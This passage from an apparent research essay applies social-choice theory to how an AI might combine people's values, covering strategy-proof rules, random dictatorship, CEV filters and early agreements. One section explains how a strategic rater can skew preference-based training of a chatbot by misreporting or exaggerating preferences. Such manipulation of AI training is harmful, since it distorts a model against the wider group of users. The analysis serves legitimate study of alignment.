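Another proposal would delay commitments instead of making collisions less harmful. Everyone would register their commitments with a shared authority, and none would become binding until a fixed period had passed. During that time, people could withdraw their commitments, and anyone who committed later could make their decision depend on an earlier person's. If Ada commits to demanding 80 parcels and Ben does the same a moment later, he can arrange to withdraw unless she does. This avoids the collision, but Ada still gains by committing first. A person could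 also defeat the system by committing outside the shared authority.

No authority could register people's values in this way. But people usually change slowly, so they have something like a trial period anyway. If Ada and Ben saw each other's movements becoming more extreme, they could agree to stop. But each would need to trust the other to stop, and each would prefer to turn back last.

An agreement not to reward hardened values might be easier to reach early, before people know whether they would benefit from hardening. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. Once they know more, the people who expect to win will no longer agree. Someone who had already spent ten years becoming uncompromising would have little reason to accept a rule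 against rewarding it.

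## Sharing rules under which extreme values gain nothing

Designers could avoid rewarding hardened values by choosing a different sharing rule from the start. The rule could still take account of what people want, as long as no one's own values change the terms they are offered.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of this condition, adapted from a 1990 result in voting theory. A rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, if and only if it works as though the AI gave each person their favorite outcome from a menu that depends only on what other people want. The Nash solution with certain outcomes fails this test. Ada got 50 parcels with ordinary values and 80 after she came to find 60 of them worthless, so her own values added the larger share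 to her menu.

Economists developed this theory to deal with lying, but a sincere convert gets whatever a successful liar would get by claiming the same values. So under a strategy-proof rule, Ada cannot get a result that her old self would have preferred by changing her values. Under any other rule, someone could get such a result in at least some cases, if people were able to change their values as needed. The theorems about lying therefore also limit what a mind-reading AI can do about strategic adoption. This is an inference, and it covers only rules that depend on people's present values, not on how or when they acquired them.

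### What the theorems rule out

Suppose 100 people vote on whether a region should become wilderness, towns or farms, and the option with the most votes wins. Wilderness has 45 supporters, towns 40 and farms 15, and the farm supporters prefer towns to wilderness. If everyone votes honestly, wilderness wins. The farm supporters can get a result they like better by voting for towns, which then win 55 to 45. The result would be the same if they came to prefer towns to farms and voted honestly.

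Changing the voting system doesn't solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one option from people's rankings without using chance, then either someone can gain by misreporting their ranking, or one person always gets their first choice, or at most two outcomes are possible.

Using chance helps a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes a scheme in which everyone puts a ballot in a hat and the community adopts the first choice on one ballot drawn at random. Ada has no reason to lie, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and she then gets whatever it ranks first. Lying also gains nothing if the community draws two of the options at random and takes a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme based on rankings is a random mixture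 of schemes that depend on only one voter's ranking and schemes that allow only two fixed outcomes. He called such mixtures "grossly defective" for making community decisions. If there are three or more options and the scheme must never choose one that everyone likes less than another, the only strategy-proof method is to draw a ballot at random, though some people's ballots may have better odds than others.

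A rule can't do better by also considering how strongly people feel, as the economist Aanund Hylland proved. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof that any strategy-proof rule that adopts an option everyone ranks first must draw a dictator at random, with odds fixed in advance. Other rules become possible if people can't notice very small differences in value, but these rules approach a random draw as people's judgments get finer.

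Dutta and colleagues also illustrate the drawback with an example in which 1,000 people each have a different favorite but share the same second choice. The draw never selects that second choice. If everyone valued it 99 percent as much as their favorite, and valued everything else at zero, choosing it would give each person 990 times as much as they could expect from the draw.

Ties are another difficulty, one an AI would meet constantly because most people have no opinion on most matters. If the person drawn doesn't care which of two plans the AI adopts, someone else should presumably decide. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of extending the draw to handle ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

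Hurwicz showed in 1972 that a similar conflict arises in trade. When two people exchange goods, no strategy-proof rule can always find an efficient trade that leaves neither worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben each own 50 parcels of forest and 50 of coast. A forest parcel is worth 3 to Ada and a coastal one is worth 1, while Ben's values are the reverse. Each starts with land worth 200 to them, and swapping all of Ada's coast for all of Ben's forest raises this to 300 each. The Nash solution, with their current holdings as the disagreement point, is that swap. But if Ada claims that forest is worth only 1.1 to her, the swap appears to barely benefit her, so the Nash solution compensates by letting her keep about 14 of her coastal parcels. By her true values she now has about 314, and Ben has about 258. She gains by seeming to care less about forest, so the value worth adopting is not always an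 extreme one.

A larger population doesn't remove the conflict between honesty and efficiency. *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) considers rules that always make honesty the best choice and whose results never change abruptly. Unless people fall into groups with no conflicting interests, such a rule wastes something for preferences arbitrarily close to any given set. Jackson and Barbera (1995) found that in exchange economies, strategy-proof rules let people trade only at a limited number of rates fixed in advance. These rules remain inefficient however many people take part.

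### A real draw and an imagined one

The main rule that Gibbard's theorem permits is a random draw that the AI actually holds. Yudkowsky rejected using the draw as a starting point for bargaining, without the AI holding it.

Suppose a region can become all wilderness, all towns, or a mixture that Ada and Ben each find 70 percent as good as their favorite. If the AI picks Ada or Ben at random and adopts that person's favorite, each can expect half the value of getting their way. Ada's opinion of the mixture doesn't affect the outcome, so she can't gain by changing it.

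Both would prefer the mixture to the draw. An AI that used the draw only as the disagreement point would choose the mixture, so Ada's opinion of the mixture would matter. If she came to find it only 40 percent as good as her favorite, the Nash solution would give her a 23 percent chance of all wilderness, and the mixture otherwise. By her old values, her result would improve from 70 to 77 percent of her favorite, while Ben's would fall from 70 to 54 percent of his.

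Gibbard proved that a more careful improvement on the draw would not avoid this. If a strategy-proof scheme must never choose a lottery when everyone prefers another, the same person decides every time.

Actually holding the draw also removes the reward for hostility, because nobody negotiates with people who want a hell for everyone else. But if those people are 1 percent of the population, they still have a 1 percent chance of creating that hell. Everyone would then really face the risk that made Yudkowsky's majority prefer an empty future.

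### Equal shares and what trade brings back

Dividing resources equally is less drastic than letting one person have everything. The table applies four rules to Ada and Ben's forest and coast, listing the value of Ada's land first and then Ben's. In the last column, Ada's value for forest changes from 3 to 1.1, the figure she claimed earlier, but the gain is measured by her old values.

| Rule | Ben values coast at 3 and forest at 1 | Ben values forest at 1.5 and coast at 1 | Ada's gain from her change, in the first case |
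|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves, no trade | 200 and 200 | 200 and 125 | 0 |
| A real draw for all the land (average) | 200 and 200 | 200 and 125 | 0 |
| Equal halves, then one-for-one swaps only | 300 and 300 | 200 and 125 | 0 |
| Equal halves, then the Nash solution | 300 and 300 | 225 and 137.5 | 14 |

When Ada and Ben have opposite tastes, an equal split without trade loses a third of the achievable value. Allowing one-for-one swaps recovers all of it without rewarding a change of values, because Ada can't influence the exchange rate. But when both prefer forest, Ben won't give up a forest parcel for one coastal parcel. He would accept two, and Ada would gladly give two, but the rule allows only one-for-one swaps.

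Unrestricted trade recovers those gains but also restores some of Ada's leverage. The equal starting shares limit how much she can win. Ben can always keep his half, so he never ends up with less than 200, and Ada can't raise her total above 333 by changing her values. That is at most 33, or 11 percent, more than she gets in the ordinary settlement. By comparison, adopting a high minimum raised her share by 60 percent when failure to agree left both of them with nothing.

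Equal shares protect Ben less well when people care about what happens on each other's land. Suppose Ada and Ben have separate territories, and Ben farms animals in a way that horrifies Ada. Stopping would be as bad for him as losing 10 parcels, and she would give up to 30 to make him stop. If deals between the territories aren't possible, the farming continues and they miss out on a joint gain worth 20 parcels. If deals are possible and they split that gain equally, Ada gives him 20 parcels and he comes out 10 ahead. But if he had first come to love this kind of farming, so that stopping was as bad for him as losing 28 parcels, she would give him 29, and he would be 19 ahead by his old values.

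A neighbor with no interest in farming could also take it up and learn to love it, as Paul could with meat. Each territory would also need protection from the others, or Ada could again use her grudge about the river to win 85 parcels.

### Equal votes

Another option is to give everyone the same number of votes to spread across the issues. A person can still gain by concentrating on fewer issues, as Ada did when everyone's weights had to add up to 1, and the total benefit can fall as a result. Suppose Ada and Ben disagree about forests and rivers, and each has 10 votes to divide according to how much they care. Ada puts 6 on forests and 4 on rivers, and Ben puts 7 on forests and 3 on rivers. Ben wins on forests and Ada wins on rivers. If each win is worth the number of votes the winner put on it, the total is 7 + 4, or 11. If Ada came to care more about forests and split her votes 8–2, she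 would win on forests and lose on rivers. By her old values, her benefit would rise from 4 to 6, but Ben's would fall from 7 to 3, so the total would drop to 9. Ben could then win forests back by becoming more single-minded himself.

People gain no leverage from adopting extreme values if each person has one vote on every question, however strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such rules are strategy-proof when a person's preference on one question doesn't depend on the answers to others. Strategy-proof rules can go beyond random draws here because this condition rules out some of the combinations of preferences that Gibbard and Hylland allowed. But if 30 people would each gain 100 from a ban on cruelty to animals, and 70 people would each lose 1, the ban fails by 70 votes to 30 and people forgo a net gain of 2,930. The parliamentary model appealed to people partly because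 it would let such a minority win.

### The multimatum

A rule could also use people's rankings of every possible outcome and ignore how strongly they prefer one to another. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes such a rule for two parties. Each party's score for an outcome is the percentage of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better than that one. The compromise is the outcome whose lower score is highest. When Ada and Ben divide 100 parcels, a 50–50 split scores 50 with both, and every other split scores less with one of them.

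The two parties can reach this compromise without telling anyone their preferences, through a procedure called the multimatum. Ada proposes a set of splits. Ben either picks one or rejects the set and proposes another at least as large, from which Ada must choose. Suppose Ada proposes every split that gives her 80 parcels or more, a fifth of all possible splits. Ben can reply with every split that gives her 20 or fewer, so she gets at most 20. If she instead proposes every split that gives her 50 or more, any counterproposal must contain at least half of all possible splits, so Ben can't do better than 50–50. Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure leads to the compromise under fairly general conditions, if both parties look ahead and know each other's preferences.

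Ada gains nothing here from becoming bolder or from coming to see 60 parcels as nearly worthless, because she still ranks the splits in the same order. If she became completely indifferent among all splits that gave her 60 parcels or fewer, which the model excludes, she would do worse. Each of those splits would then score 60 for her, and the rule could leave her with anything from 0 to 40 parcels.

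The rule does respond to changes in people's favorite outcomes. In one of Echenique and Núñez's examples, two people choose a policy on a scale from 0 to 1. If their ideal policies are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If their ideals are 0 and 1/2, the compromise is 1/3. So a moderate whose ideal is 1/2 would get that policy by adopting the extreme ideal of 1.

Caring less about others can also be an advantage in bargaining. When two people divide money, the one who feels guiltier about having more gets the smaller share. In another example, two parties split a budget between a shared project and their own spending. If one party cares about the project with strength 1/2 and the other with strength 1/3, the first keeps about 2 percent of the budget and the second keeps 15 percent. If the first party came to care only as much as the second, each would keep 17 percent, and the project's share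 would fall from 83 percent to 67. The first party would be better off even by its old values.

The scores also depend on how designers measure the set of possible outcomes. Echenique and Núñez show that, by choosing a suitable measure, designers can make the compromise any efficient outcome that leaves both parties wanting more. Each side would therefore have a reason to lobby over the measure. They also think the method would be difficult to extend beyond two parties.

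### Raters who shape AI training

AI developers already combine people's conflicting preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters may have reasons to misreport their preferences once they understand how developers combine their judgments.

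Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate what each rater values and then choose the behavior with the highest total value. In one example, two raters each care about a single quality, which could be brevity for the first and warmth for the second. One style of answer scores 1/2 on both qualities, and another scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style wins with a total of 1 against 3/4, and the first rater gets 1/2. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the balanced style's total falls to 1/2, so the brief style wins and the first rater gets 3/4. Really coming to dislike warmth would have the same effect, much as Ada's grudge against Ben's townspeople won her land. Pretending also works against a method that protects whichever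 rater is worst off.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group. The rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, such as an odd turn of phrase, because the only style with that feature suits the rater slightly better than the others.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any fully strategy-proof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total. This happens because, much as in the example with 1,000 people, a rule that always follows one rater can miss an answer that all the others love.

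One proposed compromise uses the median. For each feature of an answer, the developer estimates how much each rater values it and takes the middle estimate, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters value a feature at −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the last rater raises their 1 to 1,000, the average jumps from 0.06 to about 200, but the median stays at 0.2. The method is only approximately strategy-proof, because estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the most a rater can gain by lying. The guarantee also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently.

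Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this method comes close to the best possible total with enough raters and enough comparisons from each, but the proof assumes that the median is close to the average, which is true only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average. If three-fifths of raters value a feature at 1 and the rest at −10, the median is 1 and the average is −3.4, however many raters there are. The median protects against exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel, so it also leaves out strong feelings that are sincere.

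Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard training is closer to strategy-proof than these examples suggest. If developers pool the judgments without tracking who made them, and train on the kinds of questions the model will later face, the result is equivalent to answering each question as a randomly chosen rater would. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, this is one of the strategy-proof rules based on separate votes. Real raters are less consistent, so strength of feeling affects the result again. A rater who picks one answer 60 percent of the time influences the model only a fifth as much as someone who always picks it. Raters could therefore gain influence by becoming, or pretending to be, more certain.

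Pooling also gives more influence to whoever supplies more judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if developers pool judgments from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model won't reflect society's preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that developers don't need to hold a separate random draw for each question. They can usually train one model to vary its answers so that every rater gets the same expected benefit as from a draw. In theory, there is no limit to how far the total benefit can fall below the best possible total, because a majority with weak preferences can override a few people with very strong ones. In tests on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the random-draw method lost only a limited part of the best total in all four, because preferences didn't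 follow the worst-case pattern. But nobody making those choices expected to gain by having stronger preferences.

Some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers did worse under every one of these methods than if the model had answered at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore considered guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Most of the resulting loss comes from protecting a small number of people whom the majority's preferred answers would harm. Someone who wanted more influence could join this group by adopting values that those answers violate.

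## Limits on which values count

Designers could keep the Nash solution, or another rule that rewards hardened values, but limit which values the AI counts. Ada's minimum wins her no land if the AI doesn't count it. The AI could ignore changes to people's values after a certain date, or it could judge each value by why a person holds it, what it is about, or how the person would treat others. CEV's supporters and critics have proposed versions of the filters based on what a value is about and how its holder would treat others. Nobody seems to have worked out the filters based on dates or motives in detail, so most of what follows about them is inference.

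### A cut-off date

The AI could use people's values as they stood before anyone foresaw the bargaining. If the cut-off was 2030 and Ada adopted her minimum in 2035, the AI would extrapolate from Ada as she was in 2030 and give her 50 parcels. It wouldn't have to judge her motives, and the same cut-off would exclude grudges and vows formed after 2030.

A perfectly safe cutoff date would have to fall before 2004, when Yudkowsky published his proposal, but nobody now aged 21 or under was alive then. A date in the next few years would probably be almost as safe, since few people can have changed their values because of a proposal that most have never heard of.

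The AI would then have to reconstruct the old values. A brain scan in 2045 would show what Ada wants in 2045, so the AI would need to rely on her memories, letters and votes, and on what other people remember. She could destroy her diaries or leave misleading ones. The values of people who had written little would be harder to reconstruct, and the AI might get them wrong even if those people had done nothing to mislead it.

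Children and people born later have no earlier values to recover. Leaving them out would conflict with CEV as Arbital describes it, which includes even very young children, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. But if the AI counted them by their current values, parents could exploit this by raising children to hold extreme values. Suppose Ada has a son after the cut-off and raises him to regard 60 parcels or fewer as worthless. If he, Ada and Ben bargain as equals, the Nash solution gives him 73 parcels and Ada and Ben 13 each, instead of 33 to each of the three.

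A cutoff date would also disadvantage some sincere people. If someone gave up meat after learning how farm animals live, extrapolation from their earlier self would probably reach the same view. It might not reproduce a change that came from raising a disabled child or surviving a war. Under this rule, repentant fanatics would also keep the leverage their old views gave them. The AI could avoid that by counting later changes only when they reduce a person's share, but this would still wrong anyone who had sincerely become more demanding.

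Announcing the date in advance would be worse than setting no date, because Ada would need to hold her minimum only on that day. She could acquire it a month before, let the AI record it, and recover her old values in time to enjoy all 80 parcels. She would avoid the main drawbacks of converting, which were spending years as a fanatic and risking that her new self would use the land badly.

So the date must already have passed when people first hear of it. But then everyone can see who would gain from each possible year, and every movement would favour the year in which it was largest or most zealous. Someone who expected the designers to pick a past date could also adopt extreme values early. If the AI drew the date at random from the 20 years before the settlement, and Ada had held her minimum for the last five of them, she would average 57.5 parcels, which is still a gain but a much smaller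 one.

### Why a person holds a value

An origin test would exclude any value that a person wouldn't have held if nobody had expected the bargaining. Ada's minimum would fail, but someone who came to the same view by walking in forests would keep it, whatever year they formed it. To apply the test, the AI could work out what people would have valued if everyone had expected a real random draw, under which changing one's values brings no advantage. It could then use those values in a less wasteful rule. But the imagined lives might differ greatly from the real ones. Without the bargaining, Ada might have had a different career, friends and children.

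Most people's motives would also be more mixed than hers. Suppose she had always loved wilderness and joined a strict movement partly out of conviction and partly because its leaders promised that an AI would reward members. The AI estimates a 40 percent chance that she would have joined anyway. If it counted her stricter values only when that chance was at least even, she would get 50 parcels, and so would everyone like her, including the four in ten who would have joined regardless. If it weighted the two outcomes by their probability, she would get 62, so people would still gain by finding respectable reasons to join.

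A movement could evade the test by keeping its members ignorant. If only the founders know that the creed exists to win land, and they teach everyone else that the forest is sacred, the other members' reasons are innocent. Fifty years later, the founders may be dead and the members may be their grandchildren, who have never heard of value bargaining. If an AI looked only at each person's own motives, the founders' plan would succeed, but if it traced the creed back to its source, it would exclude grandchildren who are as sincere as any other believers.

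There is also no natural place to stop tracing where values came from. Many old creeds probably owe some of their strictness to rivalry with neighbours. If Frank is right that anger helps people because others hesitate to cheat someone who gets angry, even ordinary resentment has a partly strategic origin. A test that excluded every value that spread by winning concessions might exclude much of human morality, so the test would have to cover only values adopted to gain an advantage in this particular bargaining.

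Even a narrow test faces the objection that how someone came to hold a value doesn't settle whether the value is good. Someone who joined a campaign against cruelty to gain influence may still be right about cruelty, and may since have found better reasons to oppose it. Extrapolation should take those reasons into account, but an origin test would exclude them.

The best answer is that the test concerns incentives. A court can refuse to let a murderer inherit without finding fault with the will. Similarly, the AI only has to stop Ada's new value from enlarging her share. It could use her old values to set the size of her share and let her decide what to do with it according to her new ones. She would then get 50 parcels, which she now thinks are worthless, but she could trade them for an even chance of getting all 100. Ben, who values every parcel equally, would lose nothing on average by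 agreeing. A sincere person whom the AI had misjudged would lose the extra land but could still pursue what they cared about. This works less well for a ban on cruelty or any other question with a single answer for everyone, because people don't get separate shares to use as they choose.

### What a value is about

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes that the AI take account of a preference about a person only if it counts as concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The rule gives everyone the same protection and does not depend on how a preference was formed.

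In his parliament, the AI would drop the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before the delegates met, because the wish is about the heretics but isn't concern for them, and they wouldn't approve of it. The fanatics' delegates would then have no reason to vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates wouldn't need to make concessions to prevent it, even though they would still believe that a lottery decides the vote. The fanatics would keep their ordinary influence on everything else.

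The rule has the same effect on Ada when she bargains with 99 others from a random-dictator baseline. Her wish to put the others in a hell had doubled her share from 1 percent to 2, and the rule returns it to 1. The result is the same whether she adopted the hatred last year for gain or has held it since childhood.

Limiting which values count also protects minorities from majorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a united 51 percent who would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would hurt the 49 percent. In ordinary politics, such a majority wouldn't risk a civil war for something it barely cared about, but a powerful AI would remove that risk.

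The rule does not exclude greedy or stubborn values. Ada's minimum is about land, so she still gets 80 parcels. The same post gives an extreme case, a man who may wish nobody any harm but who values one exact design for the AI's successor and finds every other design equally worthless. Under the equal-variance rule, his favourite stands about √N standard deviations above the rest when there are N options. He outvotes eight billion people with evenly spread values once there are roughly 10^21 options, and there are probably far more possible designs than that.

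People could also get around the rule by targeting something another person loves, because the rule protects only the people whose values the AI counts. When Ben learned to love a kind of farming that horrified Ada, his new taste was about animals, so the rule would leave it alone. *a necessary membrane formalism feature* describes an AI that hurts a man named Steve by creating minds he cares about and tormenting them without telling him. The post uses this example to argue that protection has to begin when the AI takes on its aims, since an AI that already wanted to hurt Steve would find a way around any barrier. But a person looking for leverage could adopt a taste for tormenting new minds, and the rule would leave that taste alone because it wouldn't be about Steve.

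Disputes over shared things also remain. In the post's example, Steve wants an AI to treat a historical monument in a particular way. Extending his protection to everything he cares about would produce contradictions, because other people care about the monument too. So someone who wanted to hurt him could still come to want it demolished.

The word "concern" leaves another gap. An inquisitor who believes that torment saves heretics' souls wants them tormented for their own good. Extrapolation would remove his wish if it rested on a factual mistake, but people who disagree about what well-being is would also disagree about which wishes count as concern.

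The rule would wrong some people with ordinary moral views. A mother may want the man who killed her son to stay in prison because he deserves it. If he doesn't approve, the AI could count her wish for safety but not her wish for justice. The harshest case in the post about membranes is Gregg, who sincerely believes that any powerful AI must hurt heretics as much as possible, and who rejects the rule as immoral. The post argues that an AI Gregg approved of would be terrible for almost everyone. That is a good reason to overrule him, but doing so means taking a side in a moral dispute, which CEV is meant to avoid.

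### How a person would use power

Arbital's filter applies only in the fallback plan, which the AI uses if the project's contributors veto the result of everyone's CEV. In that plan, the AI extrapolates again and drops any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would act alone, without working out what others want or caring about their welfare. If the contributors also veto the new result, the AI shuts down safely.

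Arbital argues that this filter is fair because nobody can consistently object to it. Suppose Alice, who did nothing to build the AI, demands that it include the part of her that would override everyone else if it could. That part's own standard lets the powerful do as they like, and here the project has the power, so the project may leave that part out. If Alice instead says that the powerful should consider others, she is giving a reason to leave it out. Arbital calls this poetic justice and presents the filter as the smallest one that removes whatever opposes the purpose of CEV.

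The test would be hard to fake, because the AI looks at what a person would do and deletes any thought they have about passing. But someone who bargains stubbornly may still treat others kindly when given power over them. If Ada, given all the land, would set some aside for Ben, she passes the test and still gets 80 parcels because of her minimum. The inquisitor might also pass, since he cares about the people he would torment.

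The table compares the four filters. In the rows about a minimum, Ada and Ben get nothing if they fail to agree. In the rows about a grudge, a random draw would instead pick one of them, and the AI would carry out that person's wishes on everything. The conduct test assumes that an all-powerful Ada would look after Ben except where the grudge is concerned.

| Ada's values | No filter | Cut-off date | Origin test | Cederborg's rule | Conduct test |
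|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum of 60, adopted for gain after the date | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| The same minimum, reached honestly after the date | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A grudge against Ben's townspeople, adopted for gain after the date | 67.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The same grudge, held sincerely since childhood | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 50 | 50 |

Designers could combine the origin test with Cederborg's rule. This would remove values adopted for leverage and the sincere grudge, but keep the honest minimum. The combination would also be open to the errors of both, so the AI might misread one person's motives and disregard another's sense of justice.

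The conduct test judges people by what they would do with absolute power, which almost none of them will ever have. Many people who behave decently among equals might fail it, so the test could deny a large part of humanity a say. Those who failed would still have some protection, because the people who kept their say would care about others even when nothing forced them to.

### Who chooses the filter

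CEV's equal inclusion was meant to remove the motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions, and any filter brings some of that motive back. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* quotes Yudkowsky on programmers who write their own definitions of wisdom and kindness into the AI and let it look for leaders who fit them. He calls this "taking over the world by proxy" and points out that we wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to do it.

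The post suggests extrapolating the values of a small, distinguished group, such as Nobel laureates, because they would be easier to scan than seven billion people and more likely to agree. It treats disenfranchising everyone else as trivial compared with the joy and suffering at stake. One reader replied that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, which extrapolation adds anyway, rather than their moral character.

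Another reader wanted to exclude psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general". Someone replied that one person's suicidal fanatic may be another's hero, and that excluding people recreates the problem CEV was supposed to solve. A third reader extended this reasoning, arguing that if you prefer a smaller group because its values are closer to yours, everyone in that group has the same reason to shrink it again, until it contains only the people who could have stopped you.

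This objection is strongest against filters that exclude whole people. Cederborg's rule excludes some of a person's wishes and gives everyone the same protection in return, and Arbital's filter excludes parts of a person. People have less reason to fight a filter that excludes one of their wishes than one that excludes them entirely. But they would still fight over what counts as concern, and Arbital's procedure lets the contributors decide when its filter applies, with votes weighted by how much each contributed.

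Equal inclusion isn't a neutral starting point either. A commenter on the Arbital page notes that a rich person could ask for weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist could ask to include the dead, and a parent of many children could ask to include future generations. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal votes would give researchers, investors and regulators a reason to fight, because they would lose much of the influence they have now. Taken strictly, the commenter's method would let designers ignore anyone too weak to resist, even though Arbital would include uncontacted tribes and small children.

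### Agreeing early

A filter, like an agreement not to reward hardened values, would probably be easier to accept early. Arbital compares CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's number or with an average of the two. They could still agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by rules they both accept, especially while nobody knows the answer.

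In its March 2026 essay on early agreements, Forethought gives a numerical example of the value of settling while the parties are uncertain who will win. Two great powers each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000. Matching the value of the gamble for both would take 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to be gained from a deal.

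| One side's chance of winning | Units to be gained from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

A 99 percent favourite would insist on at least 91 percent of everything. Forethought proves that, in this model, the expected gain only shrinks as the parties wait. For example, if the odds are even today and each side is equally likely to be the 90 percent favourite next year, the gain will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side that is.

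Forethought is discussing resources, but similar reasoning applies to an agreement about which values count. Suppose Ada and Ben are both still moderate, and each sees an even chance of being the one who hardens and takes 80 parcels while the other gets 20. If they value every parcel equally, that gamble is worth 50 parcels to each of them, the same as they would get under a filter that ignores hardening. If they are cautious and value land at its square root, the gamble is worth only 45 parcels, so both would sign. They have a stronger reason to sign if both might harden, since they averaged only 32 parcels when each hardened with a 60 percent chance. But once Ada has hardened and Ben hasn't, she expects 80 parcels, and signing would leave her with 30 fewer.

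Existing zealots already know which limits would favor them. They could welcome a cut-off date, because it would preserve their leverage and stop others from copying them. Those whose zeal is hostile would reject Cederborg's rule.

The main danger of an early agreement is that people would make it before they understood it. Forethought cites the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each worth a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and had little experience with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with the wealth. In the same way, people who understood value bargaining could define "concern" or "advantage" to suit themselves, and everyone else might sign without seeing what they were giving up.

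Forethought suggests that parties could have to show they understood a deal before signing it, and that an impartial mechanism, perhaps using a later AI, could void agreements that were badly conceived given what people knew at the time. It also suggests that a society could cap the amount anyone may stake, for instance at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. The closest equivalent for a filter on values would be to have the AI reduce a suspect value's influence by a limited amount instead of deleting the value, so that a badly defined filter did less harm.

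Enforcement is a harder problem, because a party that later becomes more powerful has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that rival powers could jointly build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their builders. Forethought leans toward thinking such a deal is possible, but nobody has tried one, and leaders may find the idea too strange to trust.

An agreement could also include a date for review. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible to sign, since nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But Forethought warns that as an agreement nears its end, the parties may race for a stronger position before they renegotiate. If Ada and Ben agreed on a filter for 30 years, each would have a reason to take a harder position as the review approached.
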